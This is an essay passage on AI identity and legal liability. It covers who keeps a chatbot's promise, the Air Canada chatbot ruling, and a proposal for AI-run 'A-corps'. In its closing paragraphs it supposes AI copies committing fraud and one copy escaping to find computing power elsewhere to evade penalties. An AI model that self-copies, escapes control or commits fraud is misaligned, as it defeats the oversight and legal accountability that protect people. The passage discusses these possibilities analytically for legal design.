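Alternatively, we could say that one mind is present in every conversation where the same model adopts the same character. Someone who loses her account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation might feel that she has found Aura again. But the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one, and two Auras talking to different people may believe contradictory things. This view also requires characters to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for those is still limited.

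### Who keeps the promise?

Suppose that on Monday an online shop's assistant promises Maya a refund if her parcel is late. On Tuesday she either starts a new conversation with the same model or returns to Monday's conversation after the shop has switched models. Whether she is talking to the agent that made the promise depends on what we think the agent is:

| What the agent is | New conversation, same model | Old conversation, new model |
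|---|---|---|
| The model and its weights | same | different |
| The model on one piece of hardware | same only if that hardware answers | different |
| A virtual instance | different | different |
| A thread | different | same |
| A character within one virtual instance | different | different |
| A model's character across conversations | same if the character is active | different |

None of the candidates is the same agent in both cases, but Maya reasonably expects her refund in both. The obvious solution is to treat the promise as the shop's, since a company can make promises through whatever it authorises to speak for it. A Canadian tribunal did much the same in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whose discount the airline's chatbot had described wrongly. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

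In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean connecting what an AI system does with the people behind it. They think we will also need "thick" identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence those units directly. Without it, they argue, we couldn't deter harmful acts that no owner could have foreseen.

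The example of twins, Anna and Betty, shows why it can be hard to decide whom to punish. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty. If both are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may gladly take the blame for Betty, so the law has to punish both. Copies of a program can be like either pair of twins. If all copies share one goal, deleting the copy that committed a fraud achieves little, because the others will keep pursuing it. If each conversation has its own goal, deleting the model punishes many agents that did nothing wrong. And if the agent is a single conversation, it may be over before anyone discovers the fraud.

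Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts, but only an AI system with the right digital certificate could act for it. The systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of resources, leaving those with coherent goals.

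That is a prediction about a kind of company that doesn't exist yet. Holding the company liable has one advantage over trying to identify the original program, because copying a program doesn't copy its bank account. If an A-corp's manager made ten copies of itself, a court could still take damages from the one account. But if one of those copies escaped and found computing power elsewhere, it could pursue the same goal without the account, and the fine might not deter it any more than Anna's punishment deters Betty.
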